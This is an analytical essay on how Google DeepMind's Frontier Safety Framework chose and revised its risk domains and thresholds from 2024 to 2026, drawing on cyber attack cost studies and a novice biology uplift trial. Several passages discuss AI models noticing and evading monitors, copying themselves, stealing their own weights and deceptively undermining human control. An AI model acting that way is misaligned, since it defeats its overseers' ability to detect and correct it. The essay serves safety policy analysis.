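The risk at level 1 is that a company mismanages a model that greatly speeds up AI research, for instance by letting someone steal the weights. Malicious groups could then use the model to build cutting-edge systems of their own, making misuse more likely. Google said this last step would follow only if AI models at that point had capabilities like those in the other CCLs. Level 1 thus amplifies the risks in the other three domains. If no AI system could help with a biological or cyber attack, giving more people the means to build AI systems would add little risk of this kind.

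The risk at Level 2 doesn't depend on dangerous capabilities already existing, because a model that fully automated AI research would help to create them. It could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach capabilities beyond those in all the other CCLs.

In its definition of level 2, Google raised the possibility of "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". It gave no equations, but a simple model shows what the phrase means. Let *A* be the level of AI capability and *k* a constant. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress might be proportional to the level already reached:

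d*A*/d*t* = *kA*.

This is exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. If AI systems do the research, the research effort grows along with *A*, and the equation becomes

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*².

Now each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never exceeds 24. Mathematically, capability becomes infinite within two years. In reality something would slow it down first, perhaps a shortage of chips or electricity, but capabilities could still advance a long way before then.

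The sources give at least two accounts of who would cause the harm. Both of Google's rationales end in misuse. In her July 2024 talk, Phuong instead described AI replacing a machine learning researcher and so enabling "a careless actor to go ahead". Such a developer may cause harm without intending to. Google's definition of the domain allows for this because it includes the "unsafe attainment" of powerful models as well as their proliferation. Dragan and colleagues also set the domain apart from the other three, writing that its focus was on whether models would spread other critical capabilities or enable a "rapid and unmanageable escalation".

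Mowshowitz welcomed the domain but found level 1 confusing, because the misuse would consist of helping the wrong people do research and development. He also doubted that Google would release such a model, if only for business reasons. The scenario makes more sense if the model leaks or someone steals it. Even then, the threshold measures the danger indirectly, because Google defined it mainly by the effect on a leading laboratory with thousands of chips and many skilled researchers. A malicious group has fewer of both. The same model might help the group less, because the group has less computing power for experiments, or more, because the model replaces researchers the group could never hire.

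### A list built around misuse

Google defined autonomy and machine learning R&D as risks of misuse, and biosecurity and cybersecurity as risks of models assisting in an attack. According to Dragan and colleagues, the primary goal in autonomy, cybersecurity and biosecurity was to assess how far "threat actors" could use a model to do severe harm. The proposed safeguards reflect the same concern with misuse, since refusals, misuse filters and protected weights all keep dangerous capabilities from people who would use them to do harm.

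Google left misaligned AI to later versions, saying that it might require new evaluations and control mitigations. In AI safety, "control" usually means measures that limit the damage a model can do even if it is trying to cause harm. The possible need for new mitigations is a reasonable explanation for the delay, because a filter on users' requests does little against a model that starts a harmful action unprompted. Training a model to refuse may not help if the model only pretends to cooperate, and protecting the weights from theft doesn't restrain a model that the company itself is running.

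Google began with misuse because, as a member of the DeepMind team wrote in a comment under Stein-Perlman's post, such risks "seemed more likely to us to appear first". The need for new components explains only why misalignment would take longer to cover.

This claim is about which danger will come first, not which is greater. It was a plausible forecast. Some attackers will use a model that can help them as soon as it is widely available, whereas a misaligned model needs the capability, the inclination and the opportunity to do harm. But the argument is a better reason for writing the misuse thresholds first than for publishing no test of when misalignment starts to matter, because a developer who expects a danger to come later still needs a way to notice when it does.

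Stein-Perlman himself worried that an AI might scheme and escape while a laboratory was using it internally to develop other AI systems. Version 1.0 didn't make clear whether "deployment" included such internal use. DeepMind replied that the word meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, but that the machine learning R&D domain, and many of the other CCLs, would require thinking about internal use too. The second-highest level of deployment safeguards did include some protection inside the company, such as automated monitoring of large internal deployments. Google described this as protection against inappropriate *access* to a dangerous capability. That description fits an employee misusing a model better than a model acting on its own, and the DeepMind commenter conceded that the deployment safeguards were aimed only at misuse.

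Later in 2024, Shah and colleagues confirmed that the team behind the Framework had so far worked mainly on misuse but was also working on misalignment. They were setting out the logical structure of the technical risks from misalignment to help decide which research to do. The first result of this work in the Framework was the section on deceptive alignment, added in February 2025.

### From the tests of March to the domains of May

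Allan Dafoe, who helped lead the work on the Framework, later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that it grew out of his team's work on dangerous capability evaluations, forecasting and risk management. In version 1.0, Google thanked both Phuong and Shevlane for their contributions, which supports this account. However, the domains Google chose only partly match the areas it had tested.

| Area | Google's tests before May 2024 | Place in version 1.0 | Google's explanation |
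|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Hacking exercises | Domain | A rationale for each of two thresholds |
| Self-proliferation | Agent tasks | Domain, under the name autonomy | A rationale for one threshold |
| Machine learning research | A few tasks within the self-proliferation group | Domain | A rationale for each of two thresholds |
| Biological threats | Questions about hazards, outside the March 2024 paper | Domain | A rationale for each of two thresholds |
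| Chemical, radiological and nuclear threats | Questions about hazards, outside the March 2024 paper | Candidates for later inclusion | Existing tests already covered them |
| Persuasion and deception | Conversations with people | Absent | None |
| Self-reasoning | Agent tasks | Absent | None, though Google deferred misaligned AI as a whole |

Cyber attack and self-proliferation carried over with little change. The autonomy threshold is close to a definition of self-proliferation.

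Google made machine learning research a domain of its own in the Framework. In the March tests it had been a skill that could help an agent improve itself, but in the Framework it became a capability that people could use to build other dangerous systems. Google explained why the capability is dangerous but not why it needed separate thresholds. One good reason is that a model could make a company's researchers far more productive without being able to earn money or rent a server.

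The Framework probably omitted self-reasoning because of its focus on misuse. The self-reasoning tests checked whether a model could notice the monitors around it and get past them, an ability that would greatly help a misaligned model but is of little use to a criminal. On this reading, Google had no reason to include self-reasoning until it was ready to cover misalignment.

The omission of persuasion is harder to explain. Persuasion can clearly be misused, Google already had tests for it, and Gemini had influenced some of the participants in those tests. Mowshowitz called it the "obviously missing category" and assumed that Google would add it. A commenter on his review argued that AI research, autonomy, cyber attack and perhaps CBRN weapons were much more likely than persuasion to enable extreme risks, especially over the next few years, and guessed that DeepMind's frontier safety team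 thought the same.

That guess may be right, and it agrees with Phuong's remark that the chosen threat models were particularly likely and particularly tractable. The company may also have divided the work between teams. Shah and colleagues describe research on manipulation and persuasion that their team did with Google's ethics and responsibility teams, so persuasion may have seemed to belong elsewhere. A threshold may also have been hard to define. A biological attack has recognisable steps that an amateur either can or can't complete, but it is much less clear how persuasive a model must be before it endangers a society. These are inferences, as Google published no reason for the omission. It kept testing for persuasion and reported results in *Gemma 2* a few months later, so it hadn't lost interest in the capability. Harmful manipulation became a domain in September 2025.

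Google called chemical, radiological and nuclear threats potential candidates for the Framework and noted that its existing evaluations already covered them. This makes the omission less worrying, but it can't be why Google treated them differently from biology, because the same evaluations covered biology too. *Gemini* reports that, in the Gemini 1.0 tests, experts judged answers about radiological and nuclear risks in the same way as those about biology. For chemistry, Google used over 360 closed-ended questions about the hazards of chemicals, without human raters. Google concluded that, in all four areas, the models were unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

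Mowshowitz gave a better argument for putting biology first. He found it much scarier than chemical, radiological and nuclear risks because of how it scales and how easily an AI could probably help. A pathogen can spread from person to person, which a chemical or radioactive material cannot do in the same way. He still thought Google would have to check the other three. Google made a similar point in its rationale for the expert threshold, which refers to a few agents capable of exceptional harm, but it did not compare them there with chemical or nuclear weapons. Google combined all four risks into a single CBRN domain in February 2025.

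### How far "initial research" supports the list

Dragan and colleagues gave one general reason for the choice of domains, which was that "initial research" suggested the capabilities of future models were most likely to pose severe risks in these four. Google made the same claim in version 1.0, without the word "severe", and described its analyses of the domains as preliminary.

Calling these domains "most likely" compares them with others, but the rationales don't include that comparison. Each explains how one kind of capability could lead to harm, and all seven could be sound even if a fifth domain were more dangerous than any of the first four. It is easy to write an equally good rationale for persuasion. People can already run campaigns to deceive voters, but automation would significantly lower the cost and allow many more campaigns at once. Google makes the same argument about cyber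 attacks on weak targets. If the argument justifies including one domain, it is hard to see why it wouldn't justify including the other, unless Google had further evidence about how likely or how severe each harm would be.

Google cited no studies or other evidence in the Framework to support its reasons for choosing the four domains. The links in version 1.0 support other parts of the document, such as the general approach of tying safeguards to capabilities, the measure of effective compute and the security levels. Google also did not publish a list of the domains it had rejected, or estimates of the probability or scale of harm in each domain. It acknowledged "significant room for improvement" in understanding the risks in different domains, and promised greater precision in future versions.

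The test results help least with the two new domains. On launch day, Albergotti (2024), in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, called the framework "light on technical details" about how Google would carry out its evaluations. Readers could find those details for cyber attack and autonomy in the March 2024 paper, but it had nothing on biology and little on machine learning research.

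Mowshowitz went further and wrote that the document contained no risk modelling. That seems too harsh. Most of the rationales identify who might cause the harm, what currently stops or limits them and what the model would change, which is the outline of a threat model. But they don't indicate how large the risks are, so a reader can't tell whether Google thought a severe biological attack was ten times as likely as a severe cyber attack or a tenth as likely.

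Stein-Perlman had heard that Google's safety team had better and more detailed plans than it had published, and he wondered whether the company had rushed the document out before the AI Seoul Summit the following week. He gave no evidence for either suggestion. If he was right, the rationales are short more because of a deadline than because of the state of Google's research. But an unpublished analysis can't give outsiders a reason to trust the list.

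Mowshowitz also objected that the frameworks of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all lacked a category for unknown unknowns, meaning dangers that nobody had thought to list. He wanted developers to search for unexpected capabilities in general, as well as test for specific ones. Google expected to add domains as AI improved and "the external environment changes", and its assessments would cover general abilities such as tool use and scientific understanding. Those assessments might reveal something unexpected, but Google planned them to measure risk within the four domains it had already chosen.

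## Autonomy is removed and the weapons and cyber domains are redrawn in 2025

Google published version 2.0 of the Framework in February 2025, less than nine months after version 1.0. It removed the autonomy domain, expanded the biosecurity domain to include chemical, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN), and rewrote the cyber thresholds. It rewrote the CBRN and cyber thresholds again in version 3.0 that September.

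Google explained few of these changes. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2.0, lists three key updates: recommended security levels, a more consistent procedure for safeguards, and an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. The post doesn't mention the removal of autonomy.

### The two reasons for removing autonomy

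Google gave two reasons for removing autonomy in a footnote to version 2.0. The first was that most of the advanced risk captured by the autonomy threshold "is now covered by our misalignment section", meaning the new section on deceptive alignment. The second was that, for misuse, Google's threat models suggested that a model at the threshold would need no heightened deployment mitigations (safeguards on how people use a model) and that RAND's security level 2 would protect its weights well enough. The footnote seems to be the only public explanation from Google or the people who wrote the Framework.

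The old and new thresholds measure different abilities. Autonomy level 1 concerned a model's ability to pay for and run copies of itself. The first threshold in the new section describes a model that understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. A model could have either ability without the other. For example, it might be able to deceive its overseers but not to pay for a server.

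There is still a good argument for Google's claim. A model that runs only on Google's computers can't start copies elsewhere until its weights get out, and without help it has to get past the company's monitoring first. It therefore needs stealth before it needs to rent hardware, so a threshold for stealth should give an earlier warning. If Google was mainly worried about a model escaping by itself, "most of the advanced risk" is a fair description.

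The argument doesn't work when a person wants the model to spread. Suppose a gang steals a model's weights and tells the model to run online scams, spend the proceeds on servers and start a new copy on each one. The model is obeying the people who control it, so this isn't deceptive alignment. Google's proposed safeguard, an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, wouldn't help either, because the gang would have no reason to run it. The argument also fails for accidents. An agent told to keep a service online no matter what might copy itself widely just to follow that instruction. This wouldn't be deceptive alignment either, because Google's definition requires a system to undermine control *purposefully*.

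The new section was also weaker than the autonomy domain it replaced, which had been a full domain in version 1.0, like biosecurity. In version 3.0, Google described its approach to misalignment as "illustrative only", with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk and no recommended security measures. Until April 2026, when Google included misalignment in a formal domain, no binding threshold dealt directly with a model that spreads by itself. Version 3.0 does address part of this problem under machine learning R&D, where Google notes that its security measures also protect against a model stealing its own weights.

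Google's second reason is better than it may look. If a model at the autonomy threshold needs no extra safeguards against misuse, then the threshold doesn't fit Google's definition of a Critical Capability Level (CCL) as far as misuse goes. Google's judgement about deployment set autonomy apart from the CBRN and cyber thresholds that it kept, since it recommended security level 2 for all of them.

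Another change in version 2.0 may have contributed to the removal of autonomy. Version 1.0 had four levels of deployment safeguards, ranging from ordinary filters to preventing all access to a capability, so Google could have assigned autonomy a low level. Version 2.0 replaced them with a single procedure for every misuse threshold. Google prepares a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk far enough, and an internal body must approve it before general release. Google DeepMind explained that all critical capabilities warrant this thorough process. But the procedure had no lighter option for a capability that deserved watching but not a full safety case.

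A capability that needs few safeguards today may still be worth testing for, because the need can change. OpenAI has lower-priority areas for such capabilities, which include autonomous replication and long-range autonomy according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison of company policies. Google didn't add a lower tier until April 2026, and didn't use it to bring autonomy back as a domain. Google's judgement also covered only the first level of autonomy. A model that can barely pay for its own servers is much less worrying than one that can outcompete human businesses, and Google had anticipated in version 1.0 that it would add higher levels within existing domains.

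Google didn't publish the threat models behind its decision. A sensible guess is that it may have concluded that criminals who can rent their own computers gain little from a model that supports itself. The footnote doesn't show whether Google had learned something new about autonomy or had only divided up the risks differently.

### From expertise to resources in the CBRN domain

The table summarises how the CBRN and cyber thresholds changed. "Dual-use" protocols are laboratory procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses.

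| Version | Biological or CBRN thresholds | Cyber thresholds | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Helps a non-expert develop known biological threats; helps an expert develop novel ones | Fully automates attacks on weakly defended organisations; enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks | Not yet assigned |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Significantly assists a low-resourced actor with dual-use protocols, substantially increasing the ability to cause a mass casualty event | Drastically cuts the cost of attacks on weakly defended organisations; cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Level 2 |
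| 3.0 (September 2025) | Helps attackers with low or medium resources enough, in Google's "reference scenarios", to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale | Level 2 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Level 2+ |

Biology probably remained the main concern after the biosecurity domain became CBRN, because Google's only example of how a model might help cause mass casualties was a self-replicating agent.

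Google also switched from classifying attackers by expertise, as in the 2024 thresholds, to classifying them by resources in 2025. The new threshold covers a biologist with a doctorate and only a makeshift laboratory, but in version 2.0 it does not cover a rich extremist group that has no biologist. It also has no counterpart to the old expert threshold for well-funded specialists who use a model to develop something worse than any existing pathogen.

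Google never explained why it dropped the expert threshold. The nearest it came was a remark about security in version 3.0, that low- to medium-resourced actors "would be likely to experience the most CBRN uplift". This is plausible, because a state weapons programme already employs the specialists whom a model would replace. But the attackers who gain the most help may not add the most danger. Suppose a model raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, and an expert team's from 20% to 25% (the figures are invented). The beginner's chance has grown tenfold, but only by 0.09 percentage points, while the experts' has grown by five points, so the model has added far more danger by helping the experts.

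Version 3.0 added medium-resourced actors to the threshold and tied it to "reference scenarios". Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each domain, but it hasn't published them. Presumably each one describes an attacker, a weapon and the steps in between. If so, the choice of scenarios determines what the threshold measures. For instance, if every scenario used a known pathogen, a model that was good at designing new ones might not reach the threshold.

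Keeping such scenarios private makes sense because a detailed one could serve as a plan. Google could still publish their general features, such as how many there are, which of the four kinds of weapon they involve and how much harm counts as severe. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the September threshold is stricter or looser than the February one.

### Two cyber thresholds become one

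In version 2.0 Google kept two cyber thresholds but based both more on the cost of attacks. For attacks on weakly defended organisations, Google no longer required full automation and instead listed it as one example of a way to cut costs drastically. For severe attacks, Google dropped the reference to amateurs and was now concerned with "fairly well-resourced threat actors", who could attack critical businesses, government bodies or infrastructure more often if each attack cost them a tenth as much.

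Version 3.0 kept only the threshold for high-impact attacks and dropped the tenfold figure. It also dropped a footnote that gave examples of high impact, such as disrupting the key systems of a well-defended organisation or causing predictable, large-scale effects on critical infrastructure.

Google gave no specific reason for removing the other threshold. Its general aim in version 3.0 was to sharpen the definitions, which SiliconANGLE (2025) reported was meant to separate routine operational concerns from the most consequential threats. The removed threshold covered automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, which are close to a routine concern, and it had looked like the mildest of the seven thresholds in 2024. Removing it makes sense if that was the reason, provided that many small attacks can't together do severe harm.

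Google first included a list of changes in the Framework itself with version 3.1. In that list, Google explained the rise to security level 2+ but not the changes made in 2025. The definitions of the CBRN and cyber CCLs didn't change in version 3.1.

### The arguments that dropped out

When Google rewrote these thresholds, it also dropped its original arguments for them. The change is clearest in the "Rationale" column, which Google also used from version 2.0 to justify the recommended security. The CBRN entry in that version no longer discusses what amateurs lack or otherwise explains what prevents an attack today. Google instead argues that theft of the model weights could be highly damaging because the potential harm is so large, but that low-resourced actors probably couldn't steal them.

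The cyber entries changed more slowly. Version 2.0 still contains the 2024 argument about cheaper attacks on weak organisations. Google then added an argument against expensive security, that stronger defences might offset the damage from stolen weights. Version 3.0 keeps only the points about theft, defence and the cost of security. It describes how carefully Google thinks developers should guard a model that helps with cyber attacks, but barely explains why such attacks belong on a short list of severe risks.

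The column is incomplete even as an account of security. In version 3.1, Google raised the recommended level for both domains but left the reasoning beside it almost unchanged. Google still argues in the CBRN entry that the attackers who gain most from a model are unlikely to be capable of a serious theft, although the new level is meant to stop well-resourced groups.

From September 2025, the main published argument for the weapons and cyber domains was the definition of their thresholds, which depends on expected harm. Google may still have held its earlier reasons for including biological and cyber attacks, but thought it no longer needed to argue for them because other developers and governments had reached the same view.

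### What "additional expected harm" means

Expected harm is the average harm to expect over a period, taking into account that most attacks fail or never happen. Google gives no formula, but the simplest version multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose that without generative AI there would be 10 serious attempts at a biological attack in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack would kill 2,000 people. These numbers are invented. The expected harm is 10 × 0.01 × 2,000 = 200 deaths per decade.

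Now suppose that a new model, without safeguards, encourages 5 more attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%. The expected harm becomes 15 × 0.03 × 2,000 = 900 deaths, so the additional expected harm is 700 deaths. The total would be 300 if the model only encouraged more attempts, and 600 if it only raised the chance of success.

Tests of a model mostly provide evidence about an attack's chance of success. They reveal little about how many people would attempt one, which depends on motives, policing and fear of getting caught. The harm per success also depends partly on hospitals and public health. Google therefore has to combine test results with estimates from other sources to decide whether a model has reached the CCL. The definition in version 2.0 was easier to test because a laboratory study can measure whether a model helps people follow a protocol. The newer definition is closer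 to what matters, but it relies more on judgement that outsiders can't check.

The words "at severe scale" are also ambiguous. A model that enabled 200,000 extra cyber attacks a year on small businesses, each costing the victim $10,000, would cause $2 billion of additional harm a year, although no single attack would be a disaster. This model might reach the threshold if "severe" describes the total harm, but it would fall far short if "severe" describes the harm from each attack. Google limited the cyber threshold to "high impact cyber attacks", which suggests the second reading. On that reading, the Framework no longer covers the danger that the deleted threshold was meant to address.

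### Google's study of real cyber attacks

Google has published much more of its thinking about cyber attacks than about CBRN. Its fullest account of cyber attacks is *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), which appeared a month after version 2.0. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, and two of them, Allan Dafoe and Four Flynn, had helped lead the work on the Frontier Safety Framework.

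The researchers began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, spanning over 20 countries, that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Many were mundane, such as looking up published vulnerabilities, improving scam emails or adding encryption to malicious code. The team combined this record with data on past attacks and chose seven representative types, based on how common and how severe they were and how much AI was likely to help. The types are:

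- phishing;
- malware;
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic until it fails;
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications;
- SQL injection, which inserts commands into a website's database;
- cross-site scripting, which inserts malicious code into web pages;
- zero-day attacks, which exploit vulnerabilities unknown to the defenders.

Some stages of an attack have always required so much time or skill that only well-resourced groups could manage them. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of frontier AI is that it could drastically reduce the cost of these stages. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation by pricing a basket of goods. The cost-based thresholds in version 2.0 fit this argument well.

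To find which stages of an attack take the most resources, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. The experts assumed that a specialist of median skill at Google would do the work without AI tools. The team called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

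| Phase of the attack | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation (preparing the attack tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery (getting them to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to break in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation (establishing a foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control (directing the compromised system) | 3 | 6.4% |
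| Actions on objectives (stealing data or doing damage) | 5 | 17.6% |

These shares add up to roughly 100%, so they can represent an average attack, and they show how demanding the tenfold cost reduction in version 2.0 was. If AI made weaponisation free and changed nothing else, the attack would still cost nearly two thirds as much as before. Making the three most expensive phases free would cut the cost less than fourfold. To reach a factor of ten, AI would have to eliminate the cost of the five most expensive phases, so a model that excelled at only one part of hacking would fall far short of the threshold.

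The estimates are rough because only one or two experts made the initial ones for each case, and a single case can dominate an average. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the average cost of the final phase falls from $525,000 to $16,500. An amateur would also struggle with different phases than a Google specialist would. The survey is therefore more informative about the well-resourced attackers of version 2.0 than about the amateurs of version 1.0.

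Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, giving it 30 commands for each. It solved 11 of them: both of the trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on tasks such as avoiding detection, but about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made simple syntax errors or kept trying minor variations of a failed approach. The team concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough capabilities. (Later Gemini models have done much better at cyber tasks.)

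The study adds a kind of evidence for the cyber domain that the 2024 rationale lacked, because it shows that real attackers were already trying to use AI. It drew partly on how known, persistent and well-organised hacking groups had used Gemini. This is good evidence that attackers want to use AI, but weaker evidence that AI makes them more dangerous, since they may achieve nothing with it that they couldn't with a search engine. The study also doesn't compare cyber attacks with other risks, so it can't show that they belong in the framework ahead of those risks.

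Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the AI of early 2025 mainly increased the speed and scale of attacks. The threshold for weakly defended organisations was meant to track those effects, yet Google deleted it six months later. The deletion is compatible with the finding if Google thought that more and faster attacks of the ordinary kind would not amount to severe harm. Google could have used its own data on costs to argue this, but it hasn't published such an argument.

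### A laboratory test of the biology premise

Google's original case for the biology domain assumed that amateurs lack knowledge that a model could supply. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the best public test of this idea so far. It reports a randomised trial of assistance from large language models (LLMs). Most of the team worked at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

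The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. This design matches the Framework's approach quite closely, because Google also assesses a model without safeguards and compares it with a world without generative AI.

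The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

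Very few succeeded: 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

Other analyses were more favourable to AI. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped a little, but they may not have helped at all, and they are unlikely to have tripled the chance of success.

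The main result is weak evidence against a moderate effect, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

For the three core tasks, the statistical model gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI multiplied the 1% chance of a successful attack in the invented example above by this ratio and changed nothing else, expected deaths would rise from 200 to 264 per decade, with a range from 138 to 470. This only illustrates how uncertain the result is, since completing three laboratory tasks is very different from carrying out an attack.

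A second experiment suggests that models can supply much of the knowledge novices lack. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% when they answered questions and solved coding problems on a computer. The benefit in the first experiment, which took place in a laboratory, was much smaller. The two experiments used different people and tasks, but the contrast suggests that better information isn't enough to make a novice succeed in the laboratory.

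The participants' reports are consistent with this. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may teach techniques such as keeping a sample sterile better than reading about them. The models also frequently gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and reagents, and a novice may not be able to spot these mistakes.

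These results count against the simplest form of Google's premise, that a model makes an attack feasible by giving an amateur the missing knowledge, but they don't refute the whole premise. The trial didn't test knowledge of which agents are dangerous or how to acquire them, both of which Google mentioned in 2024. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which might make a real attack harder than the tasks. Better models, or novices with more practice in using them, might make it easier. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier AI. A CCL is meant to give warning of what future models could do, so a small effect in 2025 suggests that those models were below the threshold but doesn't justify dropping the domain.

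Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists can use AI more effectively than novices, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If that is right, the greater danger may come from people who already have laboratory skills. The current CBRN threshold covers them when they have low or medium resources. In February 2025, Google removed a separate threshold for experts who develop novel threats, which would have covered them at any level of funding.

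## Deceptive alignment is added and later merged with machine learning research, February 2025 to April 2026

The deceptive alignment section was the first part of the Framework to deal with a danger that Google did not define as misuse. Google said the section covered most of the risk from autonomy. In September 2025 Google renamed the section "Misalignment" and reduced it to an illustration. In April 2026 it merged misalignment and machine learning R&D into a single domain with formal rules.

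### An argument from preparedness

Google gave different reasons for covering misuse and deceptive alignment. As in 2024, it chose the misuse domains because it thought severe harm was most likely there. For deceptive alignment, it gave no view on likelihood and wrote only that it aimed to prepare for the possibility. Google DeepMind gave the same reason when it announced version 2.0, and added that the whole field should prepare.

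Preparing for a risk can be worthwhile even without a precise estimate of its probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards would cost $50 million and prevent a loss of $100 billion. They would be worth the money if the probability of that loss were above 1 in 2,000, so someone unsure whether it was 1% or 20% could still decide to build them. When the research starts also matters, because it may take years.

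However, the argument holds only if the probability is above some minimum. Otherwise it would justify a section on every imaginable disaster. Google didn't explain in version 2.0 why deceptive alignment deserved preparation when other speculative dangers did not.

Two months later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gave a fuller argument. It sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two of the thirty authors, Rohin Shah and Lewis Ho, had helped to develop version 2.0, and three others had helped to lead that work.

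The paper describes an "evidence dilemma". For most risks, a developer can release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them. That approach doesn't work for harm on a scale that significantly affects humanity, so the developer has to take precautions before the evidence is clear, which makes the precautions more likely to be useless or counterproductive. Shah and colleagues compromise by working on a risk if they can foresee how AI systems would acquire the necessary capabilities, and otherwise deferring it until there is more evidence. They deferred the risks from superintelligence and from models that edit their own weights, among others.

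Deceptive alignment passes this test because it could arise from improvements in abilities that models already have. The test depends on the paper's assumption that AI capabilities will improve without large sudden jumps. If a jump did occur, one of the deferred risks could arise before anyone had prepared for it.

The paper also explains why the Framework doesn't define severe harm precisely. Shah and colleagues deliberately leave the threshold unspecified, though they place a fatal car crash below it, because such crashes happen regularly, and the permanent destruction of humanity clearly above it. They argue that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide the cases in between. That is reasonable, but Google still has to apply its own standard whenever it judges a model against a threshold.

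### The two levels of instrumental reasoning

Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve a goal. People do it when they plan a journey, and any useful AI agent needs to do it too. Google set two CCLs to mark when a model could use this ability to undermine human control.

A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when its reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without additional safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running, and stealth is the ability to get past basic oversight. Google proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as the Level 1 safeguard. A model reaches Level 2 when that monitoring no longer lets Google detect or rule out the danger. Google proposed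 no safeguard for Level 2 and described that problem as future work.

Situational awareness and stealth are dangerous mainly in combination. A model with only situational awareness might understand that it was helping to run a company's computers but be unable to hide a harmful act, while a model with only stealth might be able to hide something without knowing when that would be useful. Google had already looked for early signs of both abilities in its 2024 self-reasoning tests. Like those tests, Level 1 measures capability rather than propensity, so a model could reach it and still cooperate fully.

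The threshold depends on stealth, though, so it may miss some dangerous models. An agent pursuing a badly specified goal might openly shut down a hospital's records system, and the staff might not be able to stop it in time. Shah and colleagues count harm that a model doesn't try to hide as misalignment, but a model capable only of open interference might never reach Level 1.

### Why "cannot rule out" matters

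Most CCLs describe something a model can do, such as making a severe cyber attack much cheaper, so an evaluator needs evidence that a model has reached one. Level 1 reverses the burden of proof, because a model reaches it unless Google can show that the model is incapable of significantly undermining human control. If the tests are inconclusive, the model may stay below a cyber threshold but counts as having reached Level 1.

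This changes a developer's incentives. Poor testing makes a model look safe if a threshold requires positive evidence of danger. A developer who must instead rule the danger out has a reason to test well, because poor testing makes the model look dangerous.

Ruling out an ability takes a lot of evidence. If a model fails all 30 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 failures without a success, the upper limit is about 1%. These limits hold only if the task resembles a real opportunity to undermine control and the model performed as well as it could.

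Google also said that a developer making a safety case would have to argue either that the model was below the threshold, and so couldn't substantially undermine control, or that a tested safeguard would catch its malicious behaviour. Either argument had to hold "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control", so the developer couldn't rely on the model's apparent good intentions.

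Google hasn't published how confident it must be to rule something out, and in practice the threshold depends on that standard. Taken literally, the phrase would put almost every model at Level 1, because nobody can prove such a negative with certainty. Doubt counts for more under this wording than under the misuse thresholds, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

### The threat model in the 2025 paper

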